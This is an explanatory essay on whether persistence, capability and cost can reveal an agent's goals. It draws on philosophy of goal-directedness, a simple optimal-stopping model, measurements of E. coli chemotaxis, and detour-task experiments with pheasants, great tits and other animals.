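# Persistence, capability and cost in tests of goals

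## Why persistence is used as a test of goals, and how it can mislead

Persistence is how long or how often a system keeps pursuing a goal after obstacles, failures or rising costs. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have used it for more than a century to decide whether an animal, machine or other system has a goal. Experimenters also treat greater persistence as a sign of goal strength, meaning how much a goal matters to an agent. In a typical test, the experimenter blocks the direct way to an outcome and watches how the system responds. If it finds another way, or keeps trying for a long time, the observer concludes that it has a goal. If it stops, the observer concludes that it had no goal, or only a weak one.

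Stopping is ambiguous evidence, though. Someone who leaves an umbrella in a café across town may know how to get it back but decide it isn't worth a two-hour trip. Someone else may badly want to get out of a locked room but never think of the window. An observer who sees only that they stopped can't tell which kind of case each one is, or whether either person cared.

### Fixed ends and varying means

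The best-known version of the test comes from the American psychologist William James, in his textbook *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; preface dated 1890). James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the poles, they press against it and never go round its edge. Romeo, with a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs the wall. James also compared air bubbles with a frog at the bottom of a jar of water. Both rise straight to the surface when nothing is in the way. Under an inverted jar full of water, the bubbles lodge against the glass, while the frog explores, swims back down and comes out under the rim. Romeo and the frog change their path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only if nothing happens to block it. James took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind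 at work.

The frog shows persistence when it keeps going after its first attempt fails. It also shows plasticity, which is separable from persistence, when it reaches the air by a different route. Plasticity means reaching the same goal from different starting points or by different routes.

James also reports an argument from the physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes. When acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. They argue that if the first movement had been purely mechanical, losing the right foot would never have set the left leg moving. If the frog moved in order to wipe off the acid, then each failure must leave it dissatisfied and drive it to new attempts until one works. This reasoning implies that an animal that gives up had no purpose, and that step causes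 most of the trouble. James doesn't vouch for the argument, which he cites to show which test these writers rely on, and he mentions in passing that sometimes the stump just moves through empty air. The experiment doesn't show whether those frogs lacked the goal or only the means to achieve it.

In the mid-twentieth century, several philosophers tried to turn this contrast into a definition that made no reference to minds. Gerd Sommerhoff, in a 1950 book, wanted an account that would apply equally to people, organisms without intentions and inanimate devices. Ernest Nagel took up the project in 1961 and again in lectures in 1977. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, treats Sommerhoff's and Nagel's views as essentially the same. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives Nagel's two definitions. A system is plastic with respect to a state if it can reach that state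 along alternative paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if, within limits, it can adjust its behaviour to internal or external events that threaten to keep it from the state. The standard example is the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90%. When drinking or sweating changes the percentage, the kidneys change the rate at which they remove water and the muscles change the rate at which they release it, until the percentage returns to normal.

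The definitions help distinguish goal-directed behavior from other behavior. Suppes (2012) recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel used persistence to explain why the knee-jerk reflex is not goal-directed, even though the body has a built-in program for it. The definitions are also suited to measurement, and Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree with at least two partly independent components.

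Nagel uses "persistence" for any compensation for a disturbance, including the small corrections of a bird flying in wind. An experimenter who counts an animal's forty pushes at a door is measuring something slightly different. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, the philosophers Barandiaran and Rama call Nagel's kind "compensatory modulation" and keep "persistence" for repeating an action after it has failed. The broad definition at the start of this section covers both, but repeated attempts are easier to count, and giving up seems to be stronger evidence against a goal when persistence is defined this way.

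### Where the test goes wrong in both directions

Some things pass the test without having a goal. Bedau's example is a marble in a bowl. It reaches the bottom from any starting point on the side, so it is plastic, and it rolls back after a nudge, so it is persistent. Nagel saw the difficulty and also required that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau considers five readings of that requirement and finds that each either counts some marble or pendulum as having a goal or excludes real cases such as the kidneys. He argues that an account of goals is bound to fail if it leaves out value, meaning what is good for something. A person can reject that explanation and still accept the marble as a counterexample.

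Habit also produces false passes, even in animals that certainly have goals. Okasha describes the psychologist Anthony Dickinson's criterion that a goal-directed action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. Researchers can train a rat to press a lever for some food, then condition it so that the food loses its value. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting from habit, on Dickinson's view, even though it would look highly motivated if judged by the number of presses.

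The harder problem is that a system can have a goal and still fail the test. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls this the problem of failure. Definitions like Nagel's grew out of cases where a system reached its goal despite disturbances, so they offer little help with goals that a system never reaches. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole but no mouse comes. The crouching fits the goal of catching a bird about as well as the goal of catching a mouse. The natural repair is to add that the cat would have pounced if a mouse had appeared. Tugby argues that the obvious versions of this repair either run into counterexamples or become empty. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real disposition that may or may not show itself, just as a well-wrapped glass is still fragile even if nothing breaks it.

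For an agent that quits, the repair must specify that the agent would have gone round the obstacle if doing so had taken little effort and it had known how. This may be true of an agent with a real goal that would not have gone round if doing so took a lot of effort. Nagel's definition allows for this with the phrase "within limits", but it leaves open what sets the limits, and most of the interesting disagreement about quitters is about that question.

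Okasha makes a related objection to the whole approach. People often pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, and when an action fails they may try another means, change goals or give up. He argues that if such behaviour still counts as purposive, it must be because the person represents the goal, since the behaviour itself looks little like the body's regulation of temperature. This seems right about people, but experimenters cannot observe an animal's representations.

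Barandiaran and Rama go furthest in accepting that abandoning a goal can be part of goal-directed behaviour. After a failure, they say, an agent may repeat the same action, adjust it, try another strategy for the same goal, or abandon the goal. Abandonment has to be coherent, meaning that the agent moves to another goal that makes sense given its wider aims. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale, finds none in the refrigerator or the pantry, gives up on the house, tries a shop and then gets it at a café. Giving up on the pantry was part of continuing to look for the drink, so whether the guest "quit" depends on which goal the observer had in mind. They also hold that some persistence is evidence against a goal. Knocking several times on a door is sensible because a single knock often goes unheard, but a washing machine stuck in the same cycle shows no sensitivity to results.

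A test of persistence lets an observer look at what the agent does next. But observers also expect giving up a goal to leave traces such as frustration, regret or relief, which are hard to see in a rat and harder in a bacterium. A system that simply halts gives no evidence either way. Going further requires some account of when an agent with a goal ought to stop.

### A model of when to stop

Besides goal strength, three things affect whether an agent keeps trying. Capability is what the agent could achieve if it tried fully, including by finding and carrying out a detour. Cost is what an attempt takes, such as effort, time or risk, plus the value of what the agent could do instead, which economists call opportunity cost. The expected probability of success is the agent's own estimate of how likely another attempt is to work. Capability and expected probability often go together, but an overconfident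 agent's estimate is higher than its capability warrants.

Suppose that an agent values success at V and pays c for every attempt. One success ends the task. Each attempt has the same chance of working, and the agent doesn't know what that chance is. Its belief takes the form of a Beta(a, b) distribution, a standard way of spreading belief over all the chances between 0 and 1. The average of that distribution is a/(a + b), and it serves as the expected probability of success. With a = b = 1 every chance is equally credible and the average is one half. Learning is simple bookkeeping: each failure adds 1 to b. After n failures the expected probability has fallen to a/(a + b + n), so the next attempt has an expected net gain of

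aV/(a + b + n) − c.

The agent should stop once the first term no longer exceeds c. Rearranged, this puts the stopping point at

n = aV/c − a − b,

rounded up if it isn't a whole number. If the result is zero or negative, the agent never starts.

The rule looks only one attempt ahead, which is enough to decide whether to continue. An attempt that loses on average could still be worthwhile if it taught the agent something useful, but here it can't, because only a success would make the agent more hopeful, and a success ends the task. Any plan open to the agent amounts to making up to k more attempts and stopping early if one works. The value of such a plan is a sum with one term per attempt, where each term is the chance of reaching that attempt multiplied by its net gain. The net gains shrink with every failure. If the first is zero or less, all the later ones are negative, so no plan is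 better than quitting now. If the first is positive, making one attempt and then quitting is already better than quitting now. Mathematicians call this the monotone case of optimal stopping.

It is easy to find cases where an agent that looks only one step ahead gives up too early. Suppose a lock has ten possible codes, the prize is worth 6 and each try costs 1. The first try has a one in ten chance of success, so its expected return is only 0.6 and the agent would walk away. But each wrong code makes the remaining ones more likely, the agent is certain to get in eventually, and the full search costs 5.5 on average, so it should persist. The one-step rule also fails when an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly, because what it learns from an early loss may make up for that loss. The rule fits tasks where each failure makes later success look less likely and the agent can succeed only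 once.

Its numbers are worth working through:

| V | c | a | b | Failures before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 | never starts |

In the first row, after eight failures, the expected probability of success is 1/10, so the next attempt has an expected return of exactly 1, which no longer exceeds the cost. Either doubling the value of success or halving the cost moves the stopping point to 18. Someone who sees only that persistence has gone from 8 to 18 can't tell which of the two changed, because the count depends on the ratio V/c. Whether V has any scale of its own is a separate question.

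The fourth row shows the effect of belief. An agent with a = 1 and b = 11 is as pessimistic as one that began with an open mind and then failed ten times. It cares twice as much as the agent in the first row but stops after the same number of attempts. An observer who assumed it began with an open mind would infer from that number that V/c is between 9 and 10, when it is actually between 19 and 20. The agent in the last row has the same V as the agent in the first but makes no attempts. An agent this pessimistic would make none for any V/c from 0 to 12, so an observer couldn't tell these values apart.

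In the model, an agent that learns from failure and loses something with each attempt will eventually stop if it keeps failing, however much it values success. This conflicts with Pflüger and Lewes's assumption that a real purpose keeps an animal trying until it succeeds. If an agent starts with an open mind and makes a thousandth attempt after 999 failures, it either values success more than a thousand times as much as what it loses on each attempt, or it isn't learning. The second explanation is often the better guess, and it agrees with Barandiaran and Rama's interpretation of blind repetition.

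### Two false negatives

A test gives a false negative when it indicates that an agent lacks a goal it has, or that a strongly held goal is weak. This happens in two main ways.

An able agent may quit because quitting is the right choice. It knows the detour and could certainly complete it, but the detour costs 12 and the goal is worth 10. Greater ability can make this more likely, since an agent with many skills usually has better things to do with its time. If the agent in the first row of the table gains an attractive alternative that raises the total cost of each attempt from 1 to 2, it stops after three failures instead of eight, even though V is unchanged. Observers also rarely see an able agent's stopping point in ordinary tasks. An agent with a true chance of success of one half per attempt fails eight times in a row in only about one task in 256. To find out where such an agent gives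 up, the experimenter has to make the task much harder or secretly impossible, and the agent may notice.

A weak agent may fail to find another route however much the goal matters to it. If it knows it is weak, it may not try at all, like the agent in the last row. If it doesn't know, it may keep pushing at the barrier, and an observer would then see evidence of a goal if they counted attempts but not if they counted detours. James's frogs show how hard such cases are to interpret. A frog with its cerebellum and medulla intact turns over at once when someone puts it on its back, while a frog with only its spinal cord left lies there quietly. The operation may have removed whatever made the frog seek to be upright, or only its ability to turn over, and its behavior doesn't show which.

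Normalization means dividing or adjusting a persistence score by capability or payoff to compare agents, and crude versions of it introduce errors of their own. Suppose two agents both match the first row of the table, but one has the stamina for a hundred attempts and the other for ten. Both stop after eight, because neither runs out of stamina before then. Dividing attempts made by attempts possible gives the stronger agent a score of 0.08 and the weaker one 0.8, a tenfold gap in apparent goal strength even though both have the same V, costs and beliefs.

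## Bacteria climbing a chemical gradient

Corrections for ability are easiest to check on an organism that has few abilities, most of them already measured. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about the closest example in biology. It swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis, and researchers have scored its performance in two very different ways. It looks barely goal-directed on one score, but on the other it does about two-thirds as well as it possibly could.

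### Turning a path into two numbers

Lee and McShea wanted numbers for the two properties that Nagel had defined in words. For persistence, an observer watches an entity make N moves and counts the G moves that bring it nearer to the goal. The share G/N won't do as a score, because something wandering at random along a line also gets nearer half the time. So they subtract R, the share of good moves expected by chance, and rescale:

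P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R).

A random mover scores 0 and one that never makes a wrong move scores 1. On an open line R is 0.5, and the formula reduces to 2G/N − 1. Walls and rules of movement change R. An entity at the edge of a grid may have only one good move out of three, which makes R about 0.33. In a corner every available move may be good, in which case R is 1 and P is undefined, because even a random mover would make only good moves.

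This is narrower than everyday persistence. Lee and McShea start from an entity that gets back on course after a disturbance, such as a homing torpedo diverted by a pod of whales. But they add that the disturbance doesn't matter, so P becomes the tendency to move towards the goal from any point. P doesn't measure how long the entity keeps going, so an animal that searches for a minute and gives up can have the same P as one that searches for a week. Lee and McShea suggest that "stick-to-it-iveness" might be a further component of goal-directedness, which would need its own measure.

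They define plasticity as Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of a straight line fitted to a plot of the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance. An entity that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and a Q of 1. If every extra metre of starting distance adds four metres of path, Q is 0.25.

### Bacteria in a channel, a finger on a warm plate

The bacterial data came from Remy Colin and Victor Sourjik at the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. Their device was a narrow channel between two reservoirs, one with a high concentration of the attractant MeAsp and one with none, so the concentration rose steadily along the channel. A camera tracked the cells, and Lee and McShea kept the tracks that lasted at least two seconds. They noted each cell's position along the channel every half second and called a move good if it went up the gradient. They then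 divided the channel into bands and calculated P for each, with R set at 0.5.

In one typical band, 14,329 of 27,560 moves (52%) were good, which gives a P of 0.04. The nine middle bands were all between about 0.03 and 0.05. The two end bands differed (−0.01 and 0.16), probably because tracks near the edge of the picture were more likely to break off and drop out of the data. The bias is small but looks real, since all nine middle bands were positive on each of the three recording days.

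Plasticity (Q) was much higher than persistence (P). Q was 0.71 for cells heading to a line about 70% of the way up the gradient, and 0.50 for a line about 90% of the way up. Lee and McShea take the combination of low P and high Q as evidence that the two properties are partly independent. There is reason to doubt the high Q. If all moves were the same length, a cell with a P of 0.04 would gain one unit for every 25 it travelled. Its average path would then be 25 times its starting distance from the line, and a Q based on averages would also be 0.04.

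Some of the gap comes from their use of medians, which a few very long paths hardly affect. More of it probably comes from counting only the cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. A cell that takes a roundabout path is more likely to be left out of the count the farther away it starts, so the long paths are missing mainly at long distances. This flattens the slope and raises Q, although Lee and McShea see no reason why counting only these cells should bias the slope. Leaving out every track that didn't reach the line also makes the measure a poor guide to whether cells give up.

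The other demonstration used one person and a metal plate marked with a 17 by 9 grid. The subject had to find a heat source under the plate by moving one finger along the grid lines from the centre. Across 40 runs, the subject first felt the heat at an average distance of 3.9 grid units, or about 10 centimetres. P was between 0.39 and 0.48 within four units of the source and between 0.09 and 0.26 from four to twelve units. Beyond that, there were too few moves to tell. Q was only 0.18.

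The person has roughly ten times the bacterium's persistence near the goal, but only between a quarter and about a third of its plasticity. Lee and McShea give this comparison little weight because the two tasks are so different. The bacteria also swam in a detectable gradient from the start, whereas the person often had to search a plate that felt the same everywhere, which lengthened the path. At least part of the person's low Q therefore reflects the limited sensitivity of the fingertip.

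The search method also affects P. The subject could see the edges of the plate and tended to move away from them into unexplored areas, which brought the finger nearer to the source more often than chance would. P was therefore positive during this search, even though no heat was guiding the finger. A different search, such as sweeping the plate row by row, could include nearly as many bad moves as good ones and give a P close to zero, however determined the searcher was.

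### What a persistence of 0.04 means

A cell with a P of 0.04 makes about 52 moves up the gradient and 48 down in every hundred. P depends heavily on how often the observer checks the cell's position, so a low score does not by itself show that the bacterium hardly pursues the attractant. Over a long interval, random wandering mostly cancels out, while even a slight drift adds up. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how fast these bacteria swim and how quickly they lose their direction. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that a cell scoring 0.04 on half-second moves would, with the same behaviour, score about 0.2 if checked once a minute and a little over 0.5 if checked every ten minutes, provided the gradient extended that far.

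The bacterium's size and way of moving also keep P low, because they make many wrong moves unavoidable. *E. coli* can't steer. It swims roughly straight for a second or so (a run), then tumbles, which points it in a new and largely random direction. It tends to delay the next tumble when the concentration is rising. It is too small to compare the concentration at its two ends reliably, so it has to swim for a while before it has any evidence that it is going the wrong way.

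The formula doesn't allow for that. Lee and McShea come close to the problem with an example of a blindfolded person in a large field, looking for a pizza in an open box. The person can't smell the pizza from more than ten metres away, so beyond that distance P is zero. They advise dividing the field into rings around the pizza and calculating a separate P for each. This is sensible because it keeps moves made out of smelling range from diluting the score for moves guided by smell. The rings show where the sense of smell runs out, but they don't correct the score for that limit. The outer rings still score zero, whether the person is starving or has just eaten.

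The 1 in the formula stands for a perfect mover, with perfect senses and perfect steering. A correction for capability would replace it with C, the best share of good moves that an entity with these particular senses and muscles could achieve:

(G/N − R)/(C − R).

If no cell with *E. coli*'s equipment could get above 53%, a cell at 52% would have made two-thirds of the improvement open to it, and its score would be 0.67 instead of 0.04. C is hard to find without watching what the cell does.

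### How fast a cell could climb with what it senses

Mattingly and colleagues solved a version of this problem for speed. The useful signal for a climbing cell is how fast the concentration is changing, in relative terms, as it swims. Receptors on the cell pick this up and alter the activity of an enzyme inside it, the kinase CheA, which in turn affects when the motors switch from running to tumbling. Information can only be lost along this chain. If the kinase carries little information about the signal, no arrangement of the motors can make the cell climb quickly. They turned this into an upper limit on the drift speed v_d, the average speed up the gradient:

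v_d/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · I / 12D_r).

Here v₀ is the swimming speed and I is the rate, in bits per second, at which information about the signal gets through. D_r describes how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles, and was 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information to double its top climbing speed. A cell would need one bit per run to know for certain whether it is going up or down, but by this limit a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

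To find I, they tracked cells swimming in a uniform concentration of MeAsp and used the tracks to work out what signals such cells would meet in a shallow gradient. They then stuck other cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration around them by 10%, and used fluorescence to record how the kinase responded in 442 cells. In another 262 cells, they recorded how much the kinase's activity fluctuated while the concentration stayed constant. From these measurements they calculated that a cell receives about 0.002 to 0.035 bits per second, depending on the steepness of the gradient.

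Separately, they tracked cells climbing real gradients. These cells drifted upwards at 2% to 8% of their swimming speed, which was 66% of the calculated limit, give or take 5 percentage points. In shallow gradients, the drift speed and the limit both rise in proportion to steepness, so a steeper gradient would raise a score like P but leave this ratio unchanged.

Researchers testing language models have since used similar ceilings, based on a model's measured abilities. The bacterial ceiling has the advantage of coming from physics and recordings of the kinase, so it doesn't depend on how well the cells climbed.

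Compared with the 0.66, the 0.04 no longer looks like a sign of weak pursuit. The scores can't be converted exactly, because they come from separate experiments and one concerns the direction of moves while the other concerns speed. But both experiments used the same attractant, and most likely the bacterium goes the wrong way nearly half the time because it has little information, and makes fairly good use of what it has.

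### Why the cell senses so little

The ceiling takes the cell's poor senses as given, and in follow-up work the group asked how much a better sensor could pick up. Biologists had long believed that *E. coli* was already near the physical limit, following a 1977 argument by Howard Berg and Edward Purcell. Molecules of attractant bump into a cell at random, so even a perfect detector would get a noisy reading. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated what an ideal cell could learn by registering every arrival. They found that real cells encode only about 1% of that information in shallow gradients, and about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered. The work came out in *Nature Physics* in January 2026 as *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*.

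Climbing speed scales with the square root of information, so a cell with 1% of the ideal cell's information should climb at about a tenth of its speed, and one with 10% at about a third. Simulations in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* agreed well with this rule. The same bacterium therefore looks efficient or wasteful depending on whether the observer counts its receptors and kinases as part of the task or of the performance.

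An estimate of a physical limit also depends on the model used to calculate it. An earlier study estimated that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about 6 of the limit, assuming that cells measure the gradient afresh every 0.1 seconds. Mattingly and colleagues argue that an ideal cell could average over 0.45 seconds, which moves the limit about 90 times farther away because it depends on the cube of the averaging time.

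Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, finds the work compelling but notes that it relies mainly on information theory and should be tested further with detailed simulations of the cell's biochemistry. He also points to earlier work suggesting that cells may not need the missing information. One such study argued that *E. coli* follows a generalist's strategy, which secures the best worst-case uptake across environments and so need not be the fastest in any one of them. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) describes conditions in which drift doesn't depend on noise in the incoming signal, and argues that this is a reason to reinterpret the low efficiency.

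Mattingly and colleagues leave open whether the cell could do better. Its sensor has to work over a wide range of concentrations and serve several kinds of receptor, which may set a hard limit. Or a sharper sensor may be possible but take more energy than the faster climb is worth. They propose looking for individual cells or mutants that come much closer to the physical limit, since finding even one would suggest that energy demands or competing tasks hold the others back.

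This resembles the difference between an agent that can't find a detour and one that won't take it because of the effort. But if the cell's sensor is poor because a better one would use too many resources, natural selection produced that trade-off over many generations, and the individual cell has no better sensor that it is leaving unused.

### Why neither score gives goal strength

Neither experiment varied how much the attractant was worth to the cell or what the cell had to give up to reach it. MeAsp isn't food, because *E. coli* can't metabolise it. The cells swim and tumble whether or not there is a gradient, so following one adds no swimming, and a cell never does better by stopping. The experiments therefore have no stopping point to observe, which is what V and c together set in the model of when to stop.

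At least some of the missing 34% reflects a limit on the bacterium's ability that the ceiling doesn't include, rather than a lack of effort. The ceiling assumes a cell that responds instantly to the current change in concentration, but a real cell has to compare concentrations over time. Mattingly and colleagues note that this alone makes the ideal response impossible.

A harder problem is that a bacterium may have no goal strength distinct from its ability. The obvious candidate for goal strength is how strongly the cell responds to a given change in attractant. When Mattingly and colleagues raised the background concentration of aspartate, a close relative of MeAsp, from 0.1 to 10 micromolar, the kinase's response to each arriving molecule fell to less than a tenth of its earlier level. One could say that the cell at the higher concentration wants aspartate less, or that it senses aspartate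 less well. Both descriptions refer to the same change in the receptors and predict the same path up the gradient.

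## Birds reaching for food behind a clear barrier

Experimenters couldn't tell a bacterium's weak desire for an attractant from a poor ability to sense it. They have a better chance with birds, because a bird can show in advance that it knows the way round an obstacle. If it later fails to go that way, it isn't because it never found the route. Detour tests put food in plain view behind a clear barrier, so the animal must turn away from the food or reach round the side to get it.

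### From wire fences to clear tubes

Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017) count at least 127 studies of this kind on at least 96 species in their review, *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*. In the best-known early ones, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put chimpanzees, dogs and chickens in front of a wire fence with food on the far side. The chimpanzees and dogs usually got round it, while the chickens often tried to go straight through the wire. Köhler thought an animal's path showed whether it had understood the problem. An animal that understood would go round in a single smooth movement, while one that succeeded by luck would zigzag along the fence until it happened to see the food from the open side, then run to it.

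Juszczak and Miller (2016), in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*, recall Köhler's observation that a dog also had great difficulty getting around a small wire fence when something it badly wanted lay directly behind it. The dog kept pushing at the fence instead of going around it, and Köhler blamed "the very nearness" of the target. Later experiments found that chickens, toads, macaques and human infants all make detours more easily when the goal is farther away, and that many animals do better when they can't see it clearly.

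Most researchers now use a short tube for this test, open at both ends and lying on its side with food in the middle. The animal first learns to take the food from the end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a clear tube of the same size. Touching the wall counts as an error, and going in at an open end without touching it counts as a success. Some experimenters score each trial by the animal's first move, whereas others count every peck at the wall, and this choice matters a good deal.

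Psychologists interpret the errors as failures of inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a direct but ineffective response. The opaque stage controls for capability by showing that the animal can find and carry out the detour. The detour also takes little effort, because it is only a few centimetres long. An animal that still pecks at the wall has therefore not considered the detour and decided against it. But a wasted peck takes little effort too, so a bird has little reason not to try the wall first.

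### Brain size and its exceptions

In *The evolution of self-control*, MacLean and colleagues (2014) reported results for 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks, the cylinder and A-not-B. In A-not-B, the animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it to another. It made an error if it searched the old place. Of the explanations they tested, absolute brain volume best predicted how well a species did. The great apes did best on the cylinder.

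The psychologist Michael Beran objected to the title's use of "self-control". In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, Beran (2015) argues that the result gives no insight into how self-control evolved. He reserves the term for cases where an animal must accept a drawback, such as a longer wait, to get the better of two rewards, whereas a bird gives up nothing by going round a clear tube.

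Exceptions to the link with brain size also soon appeared. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds match apes despite having far smaller brains. The number of neurons may matter more than brain volume, since crows and their relatives have densely packed neurons. However, parrots have similarly high numbers in the relevant part of the brain, and they did badly on the cylinder task. The full title of *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, which reported this result, raises the possibility that the task is at fault instead. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) re-examined MacLean's data and found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance on the A-not-B task. The comparison included just three bird species, however, so it could easily have missed a real ability in birds.

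Captive apes also spend much of their lives separated from people by clear panels. If animals have to learn that they can't reach through a clear barrier, some of the apes' lead may come from practice. Researchers also couldn't ensure that the food mattered equally to apes and birds. Both problems are easier to handle when comparing animals of the same species.

### Persistent pheasants

Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) tested pheasants in *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?* They hatched 200 birds in incubators and reared them under the same conditions, which let them control what each bird knew about clear plastic. They analysed the 81 birds that took part in every trial. Each bird entered a small arena alone and found one mealworm lying free and another inside a cylinder or behind an upright barrier. Every bird did both tasks, in an order that varied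 between birds. For each task, it had four trials with an opaque apparatus and, from the next day, three with a clear one. The experimenters counted pecks at the apparatus and timed how long the bird took to get each worm.

The researchers measured persistence separately. They put about 70 live mealworms under a clear Petri dish lid fixed to a base, so the bird could see them but not reach them. Its score was the number of times it pecked at the dish in one minute. The birds averaged 50 pecks in the morning and 14 in a second test that afternoon. Morning scores ranged from 0 to 110, and birds that pecked more than others in the morning tended to do so again in the afternoon.

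The birds that pecked most at the dish also made more failed pecks the first time they met a clear cylinder or barrier (p = 0.003). Birds that sampled more kinds of food in another test made more failed pecks too. With practice, birds pecked less from trial to trial, and those on their second apparatus made fewer pecks on the first clear trial than birds that had never met one. But a bird's number of pecks at the cylinder barely predicted its number at the barrier (rank correlation 0.12). If both tasks measured one ability to hold back, the two counts should have been much more strongly correlated.

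The main finding calls for caution because the persistence test and the detour score both count pecks at clear plastic with a mealworm behind it, so a bird that simply pecks fast would score high on both. Also, persistent birds hit the wall more often, but persistence had no measurable relation to how long a bird took to find the open end and get the worm out.

It is also unclear whether the persistent birds were hungrier. Van Horik and colleagues think hunger is an unlikely explanation, because performance on the detour tasks was unrelated to body condition or to how quickly a bird took the free worm. But they also report that birds varied little in how quickly they took the worm, so this is a weak check on hunger. They also suggest that highly food-motivated birds may have found it harder to hold back.

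The drop from 50 pecks to 14 shows how much a persistence count can change in one day. The birds had probably learned that the lid wouldn't give way, so in the model of when to stop, their expected probability of success had fallen. This is more likely than a large drop in the appeal of mealworms within the same day.

### When wanting the worm gets in the way

One pheasant might peck at the wall of the clear cylinder forty times before going round to the end, while another goes round after two pecks. An observer who takes repeated attempts as the sign of a strong goal would judge the first bird keener, but one who takes finding another route as the sign would choose the second. Both birds get the worm, and both had already shown in trials with an opaque cylinder that they knew how to reach it.

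If the first bird pecks more because the worm matters more to it, its strong goal makes it fail. The bird knows an easy detour but keeps pecking uselessly because the food is right in front of it. This differs from quitting because a detour takes too much effort, or failing because the animal never thinks of one. A correction for ability that treated each failed peck as a sign of low capability would then count some of the bird's goal strength as a lack of ability.

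There is good evidence that the sight of food exerts a pull on birds. They peck much more at a clear wall than at an opaque one when the same worm is in the same place behind it, although the worm is worth no more to them. This is also a reason not to equate the pull with goal strength, since an experimenter can change the pull without changing the worm's value to the bird.

Evidence on whether a more valuable goal causes more errors is mixed. One earlier study found that New Zealand robins in poor condition, which were presumably hungrier, did worse on the cylinder task. But *Repeatability and heritability of inhibitory control performance in wild toutouwai (Petroica longipes)* (2023) found no effect of body condition, boldness or experience on any of its tasks in the same species, toutouwai being its Māori name. In dogs, Bray, MacLean and Hare found that raising arousal improved performance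 in calm animals but not in excitable ones.

Weaker motivation may produce the same errors. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Utku Urhan and Brodin (2018) tested captive great tits and found that their performance slipped in the last sessions. They suggest that the reward may have lost some of its value, or that the birds pecked at the wall even though they "knew" they had to go to the opening. A bird might therefore peck at the wall because it wants the worm badly or because it no longer cares enough to be careful.

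### Learning a way round

Birds may peck less with practice because they are learning a habit of movement. Van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*. They gave young pheasants five trials with an opaque cylinder and two with a clear one. The birds pecked at the wall an average of 31 times on the first clear trial, compared with less than once on the last opaque trial.

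The birds then had ten trials with a clear upright barrier. For one group, the barrier stayed on the same side of the arena, so a fixed movement such as "go left" always worked. For the other group, it switched sides from trial to trial. When the birds went back to the clear cylinder, the fixed-barrier group made about 58% fewer pecks than on their second cylinder trial, while the moving-barrier group made about 4% more. Both groups had the same number of trials with clear plastic, so familiarity with the material doesn't easily explain the difference. Van Horik and colleagues conclude that learning a motor routine can improve a score that is supposed to measure inhibition.

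It is less certain that the birds learned a routine than that the two groups differed. When the experimenters removed the barrier for one trial, most birds in both groups walked straight through the gap, and whether a bird did so was unrelated to how much it improved at the cylinder. The moving-barrier birds also pecked more on the first barrier trial, before the two treatments had begun to differ, which suggests that this group may have contained heavier peckers by chance. Van Horik and colleagues acknowledge that a third group with no barrier training would have helped.

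The pecks on the first two cylinder trials don't fit the simple model of when to stop. An agent that gave up on the wall after about thirty failures, and remembered them all, would have no reason to start again. But three days later, these birds made about three-quarters as many pecks as before. Perhaps they forgot, or treated the tube as a new barrier. Each trial also ended with a worm, so pecking may have seemed to work. Or the pecks may have been mostly impulsive, with little connection to what the bird expected.

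The analysis also left out the birds that gave up, keeping only the 62 of 126 chicks that got the worm on every trial of every task. Van Horik and colleagues sensibly excluded the others because a bird that fails to get the worm may be inexperienced rather than impulsive. As a result, the figures cover only how persistent birds change their method, not when a pheasant stops trying.

### Great tits at the nest

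Davidson, Reichert and colleagues (2022) defend the detour test in *Inhibitory control performance is repeatable over time and across contexts*. They tested wild great tits at the birds' own nestboxes in Irish woodland. A parent bringing food to its chicks normally flies straight to the entrance hole. The experimenters hung a flexible barrier in front of the hole, so the bird had to fly lower and come up underneath. The barrier was opaque in the training phase and clear in the test. In the first year, birds touched the opaque barrier eight times and the clear one 130 times.

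In the captive version of the test, which used a clear cylinder with half a wax worm inside, Davidson and colleagues scored each approach as a success or a failure by the bird's first action. They chose this method because van Horik's results suggested that the number of pecks may depend on persistence. A bird that hit the wall twenty times in one approach would get one failure, the same as a bird that hit it once.

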